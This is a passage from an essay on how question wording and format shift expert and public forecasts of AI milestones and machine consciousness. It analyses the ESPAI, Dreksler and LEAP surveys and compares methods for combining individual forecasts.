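Like Ruth, many of the people who did give a year for 90% put too high a probability on "never" for any year to be right. A quarter of the researchers put "never" at 50% or more, and half of the public put it at 25% or more. At least a quarter of the public put it at 70% or more, so they couldn't coherently answer the 50% question either. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a "never" option may have made the fixed-probability forecasts earlier and less reliable.

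Other surveys have let respondents answer "never". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 with 170 responses from four groups of AI researchers and theorists. It asked in which year the likelihood that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". The share who ticked "never" was 1.2% for the 10% likelihood, 4.1% for 50% and 16.5% for 90%. The share should rise like this if people's curves level off at different heights.

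Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. Their median of 2075 for the 90% question therefore describes only people who think the probability will reach 90% at some point. If they had counted the 28 "never" answers as later than any year, the median would have been the year by which about 60% of the other respondents, instead of 50%, expected the probability to reach 90%.

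Some respondents who think such machines are impossible may give a year even when they can tick "never". In an earlier question in the same survey, 17.8% said that no method would ever contribute to building them, but only 4.1% ticked "never" at 50%. Some may have misread the list of methods, but others may have given a year because the question asked for one.

Something similar may have happened in the 2024 survey. The average "never" probability, over both groups and both formats, was about 34%. In the fixed-date version, the average probability by 2100 was 59%, which leaves about 7 percentage points for a first appearance after 2100. In the fixed-probability version, the fitted average for 2100 was 77%, and adding 34% gives 111%. Unless the people in that version gave much lower "never" probabilities, their two sets of answers are inconsistent.

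One possible explanation is that they assumed an AI system with subjective experience will exist eventually, and answered only the question of when. Their curves would then show the probability by each year given that it ever happens. Multiplying those probabilities by the chance that it does happen, which is 100% − 34% = 66% on average, would give the ordinary probabilities.

| Year | Fixed-date | Fixed-probability | Fixed-probability × 0.66 |
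|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 38% | 28% | 19% |
| 2050 | 50% | 53% | 35% |
| 2100 | 65% | 77% | 51% |

At 2100, the correction reverses the gap. About half the correction would bring 77% down to 65%, as might happen if only some people made the silent assumption. But at 2034 the fixed-probability figure was already the lower one, and the correction widens the gap from 9 points to 19. It also creates a 15-point gap at 2050, where the two formats had given nearly the same figure. The missing option could therefore explain why the fixed-probability version gives higher probabilities late in the century, but not why it gives lower ones early on.

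The test may be unfair to the explanation because it assumes that people who ignored "never" did so in all three answers. Someone with a "never" probability of 34% can answer the 10% and 50% questions truthfully, but not the 90% question. If people ignored "never" only when they reached a question they couldn't otherwise answer, that would raise the top of the curve without changing the bottom. The early gap would still need another explanation, but it would not be any larger.

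Multiplying two averages is also only an approximation. Suppose one person is certain that conscious AI will exist by 2100. Another thinks there is a 70% chance it will never exist and a 50% chance that, if it ever does, it will exist by 2100. Their probabilities for 2100 are 100% and 15%, which average about 58%. Multiplying the average conditional probability, 75%, by the average chance that conscious AI will ever exist, 65%, gives only 49%. If people who doubt that conscious AI will ever exist also tend to expect it later, as seems likely, the corrected figure of 51% is too low.

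Analysts could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's curve by that person's own probability that the event will ever happen. Dreksler and colleagues plan to publish the individual answers, which would make this possible and would also show how many people gave a year for 90% and then gave "never" a probability above 10%.

The fitted curves have a related flaw. All four kinds of distribution eventually rise to 100%, so each curve implies that the event is certain to happen, whichever version the person answered. Among researchers, the average fixed-date curve reaches 73% by 2150, although their average "never" probability of 29% means it should not exceed 71%. A better method would use the "never" answer as a fourth piece of information and make each curve level off at 100% minus that person's "never" probability.

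### One curve from many

Once each person has a curve, analysts have to combine them into one. They can do this vertically, by choosing a year and averaging everyone's probabilities, or horizontally, by choosing a probability and averaging everyone's years. Either way, they can use a mean, a median or a more elaborate method.

Suppose Omar thinks there is a 2% chance of an AI system with subjective experience by 2050, and Lena thinks there is a 60% chance. The mean is 31%. Another way to combine their answers is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). Omar's odds are about 0.02 and Lena's are 1.5. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives about 0.17, which converts back to a probability of 15%. The median of two answers is by convention their midpoint, so here it equals the mean. If we add Ruth, who says 50%, the median becomes 50% and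 the mean about 37%.

| Answers for 2050 | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 60% | 31% | 31% | 15% |
| 0.2%, 60% | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 2%, 50%, 60% | 37% | 50% | 24% |
| 0.2%, 50%, 60% | 37% | 50% | 13% |

If Omar changes his answer from 2% to 0.2%, he goes from thinking the event unlikely to almost ruling it out. The mean hardly changes and the median of the three answers stays the same, but the geometric mean of odds falls by about half or more. This sensitivity is an advantage if Omar has good reasons for his confidence and a drawback if he is overconfident.

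The geometric mean also fails when anyone is certain. A single answer of 0% makes the result 0% whatever everyone else says, and if another person answers 100%, the result is undefined. Adamczewski could not use it for ESPAI, because in almost any year many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Analysts can avoid this problem by replacing extreme answers with less extreme ones. If they treat everything below 10% as 10%, Omar and Lena's result rises from 15% to 29%, close to their mean. Adamczewski similarly found that the ordinary mean for ESPAI is roughly what the geometric mean gives after probabilities below 10% are raised to 10% and those above 90% are lowered to 90%. He did not recommend this method for a headline result, because the result depends heavily on the limits chosen.

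Averaging years has a more basic problem, which is that a forecast cannot be much earlier than today but can be arbitrarily late. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the latest available year was 5000, the mean year for 90% was 2183 and the median was 2075. Some ESPAI respondents entered far larger numbers. When they were asked how many years it would take for full automation of all occupations to become 10% likely, the median answer was 40 years and the mean was about 508,000. If even one person's curve levels off below 90%, that person's year for 90% is infinite, and so is the mean.

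The median avoids this, because it depends only on such a person's answer being later than the middle one, not on how much later. It also gives the same curve whether we take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Adamczewski believed this was probably a theorem but had not proved it. It holds for an odd number of people, because the median probability for 2050 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of them give at least 30% for 2050. Those are the same people whose curves reach 30% by 2050, so the median year for 30% must also be 2050 or earlier. The same reasoning works for any year and any probability. For an even number, taking the halfway point between the two middle answers can make the two curves differ, as it does for Omar and Lena, but in a survey of hundreds of people the difference is usually tiny.

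Adamczewski chose the median for this convenience, but had very little confidence that it was better than the mean. In ESPAI, the median curve begins below the mean curve and ends above it, so the forecast looks more confident. The same pattern appears in both formats of the 2024 survey, where using medians makes the format effect look much bigger. The gap between formats at 2034 is 9 points with means and 16 with medians, and at 2100 it is about 13 and 24. The size of the format effect can therefore be compared across surveys only if the analysts averaged in the same way.

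Analysts often finish by combining the two formats. The researchers' median fitted probability for 2100 was 71% in the fixed-date version and 90% in the fixed-probability version. The median for both groups together was also 90%, so a reader who saw only that figure would not know that the half of researchers given the fixed-date version had much lower probabilities. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion undefined when it depends so much on the question, but he thinks analysts have to combine the formats to produce a useful forecast, provided that they also make the separate results available.

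## The same effect in forecasts of AI capabilities

The longest record of the format effect comes from ESPAI, in which AI Impacts has used both formats since 2016. Its timing questions are about what AI systems will be able to do, so researchers can answer them without any view on consciousness. If the two formats give different answers there too, doubts about machine consciousness cannot fully explain the difference in the 2024 survey of subjective experience.

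The ESPAI forecasts are old. Most of the detailed results come from October 2023, and researchers who answered a year later expected both HLMI and FAOL sooner. The difference between the formats is still good evidence that the format affects the answers, because both halves of the sample answered in the same few weeks and had seen the same progress in AI.

### "Chance date bias"

In 2016, AI Impacts found the effect among the AI researchers who answered the first ESPAI and among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, whom it questioned while preparing the survey. It reports that fixed-date forecasts were consistently later in both groups, and calls this "chance date bias". AI Impacts says it does not know which format is more reliable, although the name suggests that one kind of answer is wrong.

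The Mechanical Turk answers suggest that the effect is not limited to experts, but AI Impacts gives no sample sizes for them, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the 2016 survey had 352 respondents, or about 176 for each format if the split was even.

The effect's consistency across milestones is also weaker evidence than it seems. ESPAI keeps each respondent on one format, so the same people produce all of that format's forecasts. If, by chance, the fixed-probability half of a small survey contained more researchers who expect rapid progress, its forecasts would be earlier for truck drivers, surgeons and every other occupation. That one chance difference would look like many confirmations of a format effect. Such differences matter less in larger samples, so the 2023 edition is much better evidence than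 the 2016 one.

### How ESPAI assigns the formats

For the 2023 edition, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which let the survey cover more subjects without becoming longer. The random draws were independent, except that AI Impacts gave each respondent all their timing questions in the same format, either fixed-date or fixed-probability, to reduce confusion.

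Respondents gave either the years by which each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, or the probabilities that it would be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years (10, 20 and 40 for HLMI). In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, roughly half in each format. The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, with about 250 estimates for each task, or 125 in each format.

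The low response rate makes it harder to know what AI researchers in general believe, but it has little effect on the comparison between formats. If researchers who expect rapid progress were more willing to reply, they would be overrepresented in both halves of the sample.

Dropout after people saw the questions is a more serious worry, because one format might put off people who would have answered the other. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

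### The 2023 answers

Adamczewski gives the medians before any curve fitting. The table shows how many years from the survey each answer refers to.

| Milestone | Fixed-probability version | Fixed-date version |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% likely within 5 years, 50% within 20, 90% within 50 | 10% likely within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% likely within 40 years, 50% within 70, 90% within 100 | 0% likely within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

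The 10% and 50% probabilities of HLMI appear in both columns, so the two formats can be compared directly. Researchers who were given a probability and asked for a year put the 10% likelihood 5 years away and the 50% likelihood 20 years away. Researchers who were given a year and asked for a probability put them twice as far away, at 10 and 40 years.

Dropouts could not easily have caused this difference. Including the missing answers would raise the fixed-probability median from 20 to 40 years only if roughly a third of that group had dropped out, all of them with later forecasts, and nobody like them had dropped out of the other group.

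The curves that AI Impacts fitted to the answers also differ by a factor of two. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the curve for the half of the sample that named years (the fixed-probability version) reaches a 50% likelihood of HLMI in 17 years, at about 2040. The curve for the half that named probabilities (the fixed-date version) reaches it in 34 years, at about 2057. The survey's headline forecast, which combines the formats, is 2047, 24 years away.

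A gap of 17 years is large compared with other differences in the same survey. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. The change that drew the most attention was a 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 editions.

The FAOL answers are harder to compare because the two versions mostly cover different parts of the curve. This makes the fixed-date column look misleadingly sceptical when read across the table, with probabilities of 0%, 2% and 10% against 10%, 50% and 90%. The two sets of medians overlap only at 10%, which is the highest median in the fixed-date version and the lowest probability that the fixed-probability version asked about. The fixed-probability version puts that 10% chance 40 years away and the fixed-date version puts it 50 years away, a much smaller proportional difference than for HLMI. The fixed-date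 version did not ask about anything more than 50 years away, so its answers cannot be used to check the 70 and 100 years in the other column.

ESPAI also estimated the timing of human-level AI without using either format. Researchers estimated what fraction of the remaining distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, and AI Impacts projected that rate forward. The later journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a median projection of 19 years. This is closer to 17 years than to 34, but it only weakly supports the fixed-probability answers, because the projection covers one area of AI at a time rather than every human task and ignores any acceleration.

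### Early and late forecasters

Adamczewski also gives the 15th and 85th percentiles, which help show whether the format affects people across the range or only those in the middle, as the median alone cannot. If the group asked for years and the group asked for probabilities have the same beliefs, the earliest years should correspond to the highest probabilities. The 15th percentile for years is therefore comparable to the 85th percentile for probabilities.

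| HLMI forecasts | Years until 10%, 50% and 90% likely | Probability within 10, 20 and 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Early end | 2, 7 and 15 | 50%, 75% and 95% |
| Median | 5, 20 and 50 | 10%, 30% and 50% |
| Late end | 20, 50 and 100 | 0%, 4% and 10% |

The effect appears in all three rows. At the early end, the year of 50% likelihood moves from 7 years away to 10, and the year of 90% likelihood moves further, from 15 years away to between 20 and 40. At the late end, the year of 10% likelihood doubles from 20 years away to 40, as it does at the median.

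At the early end of the FAOL answers, the two versions agree at 10 years and then diverge. In the fixed-probability version, the 15th percentiles are 10 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 35 years for 90%. In the fixed-date version, the 85th percentiles are 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 60% within 50. The answers are therefore 20 percentage points apart at 20 years, and the fixed-date answer is only 60% at 50 years, 15 years after the fixed-probability answer reaches 90%.

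The exact match at 10 years may be partly luck. Only about 60 people in each format gave answers beyond these percentiles, and people tend to give round numbers such as 10 years and 10%. But the later gap is too wide for rounding to explain.

### When could a machine replace a retail salesperson?

Before answering the FAOL question, the respondents who received it gave forecasts for four specific occupations, including retail salesperson. Most of them expected the retail job to become automatable much sooner than all jobs together, so their forecasts for it show whether the effect also occurs when the event seems fairly close.

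In the fixed-date version, the median probability for 2043 was 50%. In the fixed-probability version, about 85% of the people asked to name a year for 50% likelihood chose 2043 or earlier. Similarly, the median probability for 2073 was 90%, but more than 85% of the people asked to name a year for 90% likelihood chose an earlier one.

As with the forecasts for 2100, comparing shares of respondents gives a minimum size for the disagreement. At least 85% of the fixed-probability group said the likelihood would reach 50% by 2043. In the fixed-date group, a quarter gave a probability of 30% or less for 2043, so at most 75% can have given 50% or more. The two shares should match, but they differ by at least 10 percentage points, and could differ by as much as 35 if barely half of the fixed-date group gave 50% or more.

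With about 390 people in each format, random assignment alone would very rarely produce even the smallest of these gaps. The retail example is therefore stronger evidence than the FAOL medians, although the same people answered both questions.

More than a quarter of the people given the year 2073 in the fixed-date version answered with a probability of 100%. The fixed-probability version also cannot record this certainty, because someone equally certain could only name an early year for 90%, and would look like a person who still had some doubt.

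### The effect from one edition to the next

The 2022 edition had 738 respondents, and the fixed-date version produced systematically later forecasts, as it did in 2016 and 2023. This repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is general, because AI Impacts used almost the same questions each time and drew respondents from overlapping groups. The 2016 and 2022 editions covered two venues, and the 2023 edition added four more.

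Since the format can change the HLMI forecast by 17 years, a survey that switched formats between editions could show a large change even if nobody had changed their mind. ESPAI avoids this by using both formats every time and giving them equal weight. AI Impacts also compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts of fixed-probability respondents alone. These were significantly earlier in 2023 for both HLMI (p = 0.0001) and FAOL (p = 0.0052), so the mix of formats cannot explain the trend.

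*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, held in 2016. Its median forecasts for FAOL in that format were a 10% likelihood within 50 years, 50% within 100 years and 90% within 200 years. In the 2023 survey, the medians were 40, 70 and 100 years. The 90% date changed most, moving from 2216 to 2123, while the 10% date moved only from 2066 to 2063.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, 2,052 of the 19,874 researchers invited responded, and the analysis includes 1,580 of them. The forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098.

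Each of these is a single combined year, which does not show how far apart the formats were. If they still differed by a factor of two, the combined HLMI forecast of 18 years would correspond to about 13 years in the fixed-probability version and 26 in the fixed-date version, or roughly 2037 and 2050. The gap would have shrunk from 17 years to 13 only because the whole forecast was nearer. Analysts who want to know whether researchers have become more consistent should therefore compare the ratio between the formats, not just the difference in years.

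### Later, flatter or both

When AI Impacts described chance date bias, it had not seen the effect anywhere else. Few surveys could have revealed it, because a survey must ask some people for years and comparable people for probabilities. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, and when Caviola and Saad asked about timing, they asked only for probabilities. Experiments on other technologies, such as fusion power or crewed flights to Mars, could show whether the effect is specific to AI, but such experiments seem scarce.

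The 2024 survey of subjective experience randomised the format, and its results only partly match ESPAI's because the curves differ in shape. A curve can be later than another without being flatter. If the fixed-date version simply delayed every HLMI forecast by 20 years, the median years of 10%, 50% and 90% likelihood would move from 5, 20 and 50 years away to 25, 40 and 70. The probability within 20 years would then be below 10%, but the actual median was 30%, so a uniform delay does not fit.

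Stretching the fixed-probability curve fits the fixed-date answers much better. Doubling the time to each of its three points puts them 10, 40 and 100 years away. This matches the fixed-date medians of 10% within 10 years and 50% within 40, and it puts the probability within 20 years between those two, as the answers do. The fixed-date probability for t years ahead is therefore about the fixed-probability curve's value at t/2. The match is probably less exact than it looks because the answers are rounded, but stretching does make the curve both later and flatter.

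AI Impacts noticed something similar in 2016. In its graph of the medians for several occupations, all occupations together and HLMI, the curves for one question format are consistently "a little flatter" than those for the other. The flatter curves are presumably the fixed-date ones, because AI Impacts presents the graph as an example of fixed-date forecasts being later.

No stretch of this kind fits the forecasts of subjective experience. The median AI researcher in the fixed-probability version of that survey named 2030, 2050 and 2100, which were 6, 26 and 76 years away. Doubling those times would put the 10% point 12 years away, leaving less than a 10% chance within 10 years. Yet the median researcher in the fixed-date version gave 25% for 2034, which was 10 years away. The fixed-date curve is flatter here too, but it crosses the fixed-probability curve instead of staying below it.

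The contrast is surprising because the fixed-probability answers in the two surveys are quite similar.

| Median AI researcher | Years until 10%, 50% and 90% likely | Probability within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, October 2023 | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% |
| Subjective experience, May 2024 | 6, 26 and 76 | 25% |

The years imply that researchers expect HLMI slightly before subjective experience, but the probabilities for the next 10 years imply that subjective experience is more likely to come first. The comparison is loose because the surveys had different respondents and were seven months apart. Still, both recruited people who had published at leading AI venues, and seven months is a short time for researchers to change their minds about which will come first.

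For distant dates, the fixed-probability version gives higher probabilities in both surveys. Researchers answering the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. Catastrophes and decisions not to build, two of the main reasons experts gave for thinking that digital minds might never exist, should therefore hardly affect HLMI forecasts, yet the formats still disagree about the distant future.

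The usual summary of ESPAI, that fixed dates produce later forecasts, is therefore unreliable for subjective experience. Someone who had only the fixed-date answer of 25% for 2034 might raise it to allow for the format, as the HLMI results would suggest. That would move the forecast further from the fixed-probability answer, which is about 18% for 2034 on a straight line between that version's median dates of 2030 and 2050.

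## Other wording effects in technology forecasts

In the 2023 ESPAI, asking for a probability instead of a year doubled the forecast time until HLMI was 50% likely. Other wording changes have moved forecasts further, but the evidence for them is less clear. Some comes from randomly assigning respondents to different wordings, and some is only critics' reasoning about a question that every respondent saw in the same form.

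### Tasks and occupations

ESPAI asks about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

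In both formats, the forecasts put FAOL later than machines being able to do every task, a gap that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls surprising. An occupation is either one complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or close to able, to do every occupation. If anything, FAOL should come first, because people do many things that aren't part of any occupation.

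HLMI covers every task, including deciding which tasks matter most on a given day. A hospital manager's need to set such priorities therefore doesn't show that an occupation is more than its tasks.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts narrowed from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in December 2024. Both forecasts also moved closer to the present, so the narrower gap doesn't mean that researchers have become more consistent. In all three surveys, the FAOL forecast was about four times as far from the survey date as the HLMI forecast.

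Respondents were randomly assigned their questions, so differences between respondents are very unlikely to explain the gap. But the two sets of questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation", and those other differences could explain it. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Someone who expects a war or an economic collapse could therefore give a later year for FAOL without contradicting themselves.

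That instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap. In Adamczewski's figures, the average FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, when the average HLMI curve is already above 50%. Even if a disruption would prevent automation altogether, researchers would have to give a disruption about a 60% chance of happening by 2051 to bring 50% down to 20%. This is a rough calculation from averages, but 60% is a very high probability for such a disruption.

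The order of the questions may matter more. After forecasting the automation of the four specific occupations, FAOL respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77). Many respondents therefore had a hard case in mind, often close to their own work, when they reached the FAOL question, while the HLMI group had not been asked to think of the hardest task.

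*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also suggests that people may picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may answer about adoption despite the instruction. Adamczewski found that the fitted FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, while the HLMI probabilities do not. This could be because respondents read the question in two different ways or because they disagree about the last few jobs. To find out which feature of the questions matters, AI Impacts would have to vary one feature at a time, for example by giving half of the FAOL group the instruction about disruption.

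### One forecast or two?

AI Impacts reports the HLMI and FAOL forecasts separately. Adamczewski would combine them, because he thinks readers will remember only one number whatever the report contains. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a forecast for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both that and the later FAOL date. He also argues that separate results let readers pick whichever date suits their preconceptions.

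He pools the answers to both questions, giving extra weight to the FAOL answers because fewer people gave them, and takes the median.

| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% likely | 50% likely | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL row comes from Adamczewski's own calculation, which puts the 50% year at 2110 instead of the published 2116. In the last column, the pooled forecast reaches 80% before either of its parts does because he also switched from the mean to the median. A minority of very late forecasts affects the median much less, so comparing the rows does not isolate the effect of pooling.

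The strongest reason not to combine the forecasts is that nobody knows why they differ. If respondents were thinking of different events, the combined date of 2073 is not a forecast of either. That date also depends on giving the two wordings equal weight, and adding a third wording would change it. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines fixed-date and fixed-probability answers, so anyone who objects to combining forecasts on principle should also object to the published HLMI forecast.

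This reply is only partly convincing, because the HLMI and FAOL questions, unlike the fixed-date and fixed-probability questions, do not share a definition. But his evidence about citations is a good reason not to rely on readers to find the second number. He recommends that even the shortest summary give two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. A summary could also give both 50% years in one sentence, which would address his concern about selective reporting without combining answers about two possibly different events.

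### Percentages and odds

Research on catastrophic risk shows a far larger effect, at least as a ratio. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions). The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

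The Institute's full report, published in 2023, adds a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the Institute asked respondents from the same sample to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance. It first showed them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

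This was a follow-up, not a comparison between groups assigned at random. It introduced the new format and the examples together, so either or both may have lowered the answers. Someone who felt that extinction was about as far-fetched as a given baby becoming president would have answered close to 1 in 10 million, which is near the median.

Research on how people read risks gives some reason to expect the format alone to affect answers. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive "1 in 20 people" as a greater risk than "5%". A person would therefore have to give a lower probability in the "1 in X" format to express the same feeling of risk. Percentages are also awkward below 1%, where they need decimals. Neither point makes a factor of 750,000 seem likely unless the examples also affected the answers.

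Readers commenting on the announcement disagreed about whether the answer format or the examples mattered more. One thought that percentages anchor people to numbers between 1 and 99, so they start from that range and don't move far enough from it. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test with two groups. One group would see the lightning and presidency examples as percentages, and the other would see only common events, such as rolling a five, in the "1 in X" format. If estimates fell in the first group but not in the second, the examples would be responsible.

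The public's answers don't show how experts would respond, and the two people who discussed this had no data on experts. One, an Institute employee writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The other, the reader who had raised the problem, agreed but pointed out that a drop of three or four orders of magnitude would still change the estimates greatly.

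Avital Morris, writing with the Institute about plans for another tournament, explains that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked about them. As one remedy, the Institute was considering asking respondents whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, so that they don't have to produce a number unaided.

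At least one forecast of machine consciousness is low enough for a "1 in X" format to matter. Dreksler and colleagues asked for a number between 0% and 100%, and explained what answers of 0%, 50% and 100% meant. The researchers they surveyed gave a median probability of 1% that an AI system with subjective experience already existed in 2024, which is ten times Sebo and Long's threshold for moral consideration. If a "1 in X" question lowered that median by a little more than a factor of ten, a tiny fraction of the drop in the extinction survey, it would fall below the threshold. Forecasts for 2100 are much less vulnerable to this effect, because someone who thinks an event is more likely than not has no reason to answer "1 in a million".

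### Three scenarios for 2030

The Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The Institute first reported that experts, on average, gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

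Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that the slow scenario was already very ambitious and that respondents could not choose anything less ambitious. The label "slow" might lead them to treat the scenario as the minimum and expect more progress than they otherwise would. As evidence that progress could fall short of this scenario, Bouchard noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

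Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that respondents had to choose the scenario that would best match reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He said that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that other LEAP questions allowed for very little progress. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If so, people who read the same description disagreed about the present as well as the future, and their answers mix the two disagreements.

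Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the Institute, argued that the answers were evidence against a large wording effect. He thought respondents would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had found it implausibly ambitious. Bouchard answered that if the figure had been 95%, someone could equally have said that respondents had not been misled by the wording. This is a fair criticism, and a low figure for "slow" would also be expected if the labels had pulled people towards the middle. Tereick also made a better suggestion, to look for a mismatch between these answers and those to LEAP's other questions, but Bouchard found the questions hard to compare.

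A separate objection concerned what the percentages measured. The question did not ask for the probability of each scenario. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030. A blogger known as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that these can differ considerably. Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she still expects 20% to. The average share, weighted by her probabilities, is:

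0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

LEAP scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is 36%. Under absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Her best answer under squared error would equal her actual probability of rapid progress, 23%, only if she expected the panel to be unanimous and correct.

Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a long survey. One respondent, the forecaster David Mathers, said he took the question to be how likely each scenario was to get the most votes. As titotal points out, nobody can now tell which question each person was answering.

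The Institute corrected the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*, which now say the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the Institute defended asking about the panel because researchers can score such a forecast in 2030, whereas people may never agree on how rapid progress was. He also said the problem, which involved one of 18 questions, had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the other results. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario directly and adding a question about the panel for scoring.

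The correction clarified what the 23% means, but not whether a less ambitious slow scenario would have changed it. Neither side had results from giving a second version to a random part of the panel. Murphy said LEAP was including wording tests and would publish more about them.

### Are there settled forecasts to measure?

The table compares these cases with the format effect.

| Change in the question | Results | Ratio | Basis for the comparison |
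|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a year or a probability (HLMI) | 50% likely in 17 or 34 years | 2 | Random assignment, same definition |
| Tasks or occupations | 50% likely in 24 or 93 years | About 4 | Random selection, but the instructions and earlier questions also differed |
| Percentage or "1 in X" (extinction) | 5% or 1 in 15 million | 750,000 | Follow-up survey, with examples added |
| A less ambitious "slow" scenario | Only one version | Unknown | None |

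The effect of asking for odds is much larger than the format effect when measured as a ratio, but smaller when measured in percentage points. Going from 5% to 1 in 15 million is a change of about 5 points, while the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 50% in one format and 30% in the other, a change of 20 points. The effect of odds matters more to someone who would act on a risk of 1 in 1,000, while the format effect matters more to someone who would act only when an event is more likely than not.

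If people had exact forecasts in mind and reported them faithfully, changing only the format of a question would not change their answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* dealt with the format effect by averaging the two formats. Averaging makes sense if each person has a settled forecast and the formats push answers away from it in opposite directions. If people have no settled forecast, the average mainly reflects which wordings the survey happened to include.

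Another result from the 2023 ESPAI suggests that many researchers had not worked out a number in advance. When AI Impacts asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot". Yet the middle 70% of fixed-date answers for the probability of HLMI within 20 years ranged from 4% to 75%. Researchers who had compared forecasts with colleagues would probably have noticed such a wide spread.

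The answers are not arbitrary, though. FAOL came out about four times as far away as HLMI in three surveys, which would be unlikely if researchers had invented their answers on the spot. In the Institute's tournament, few participants changed their minds despite months of debate and payments for persuading others, although they may have stuck to their estimates because they had already written them down. People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that a general outlook shapes their individual estimates, but it could also mean that some people use higher numbers than others.

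The most likely explanation is that most respondents have a real but vague belief, and turn it into a number when asked. Suppose a researcher thinks AI will probably have subjective experience by the end of the century, but has never considered exactly how likely that is. She might say 70% if asked about 2100, but also say 2100 if asked when the probability will reach 90%, because the end of the century is the only date she has in mind. Both answers express her belief reasonably well, but neither measures a more exact belief.

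Surveys can still detect changes in vague beliefs if the wording stays the same. ESPAI detected such changes between 2022 and 2023, although no single forecast year describes what researchers believed in either survey.

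## Why the two questions can draw different answers

Psychologists have studied how people turn vague beliefs into numbers. They have asked about quantities that are easier to check than the arrival of conscious AI, such as national populations, and about ones that people have more reason to think about, such as how long they will live. Their experiments suggest several reasons why people answer differently when asked for a date than when asked for a probability.

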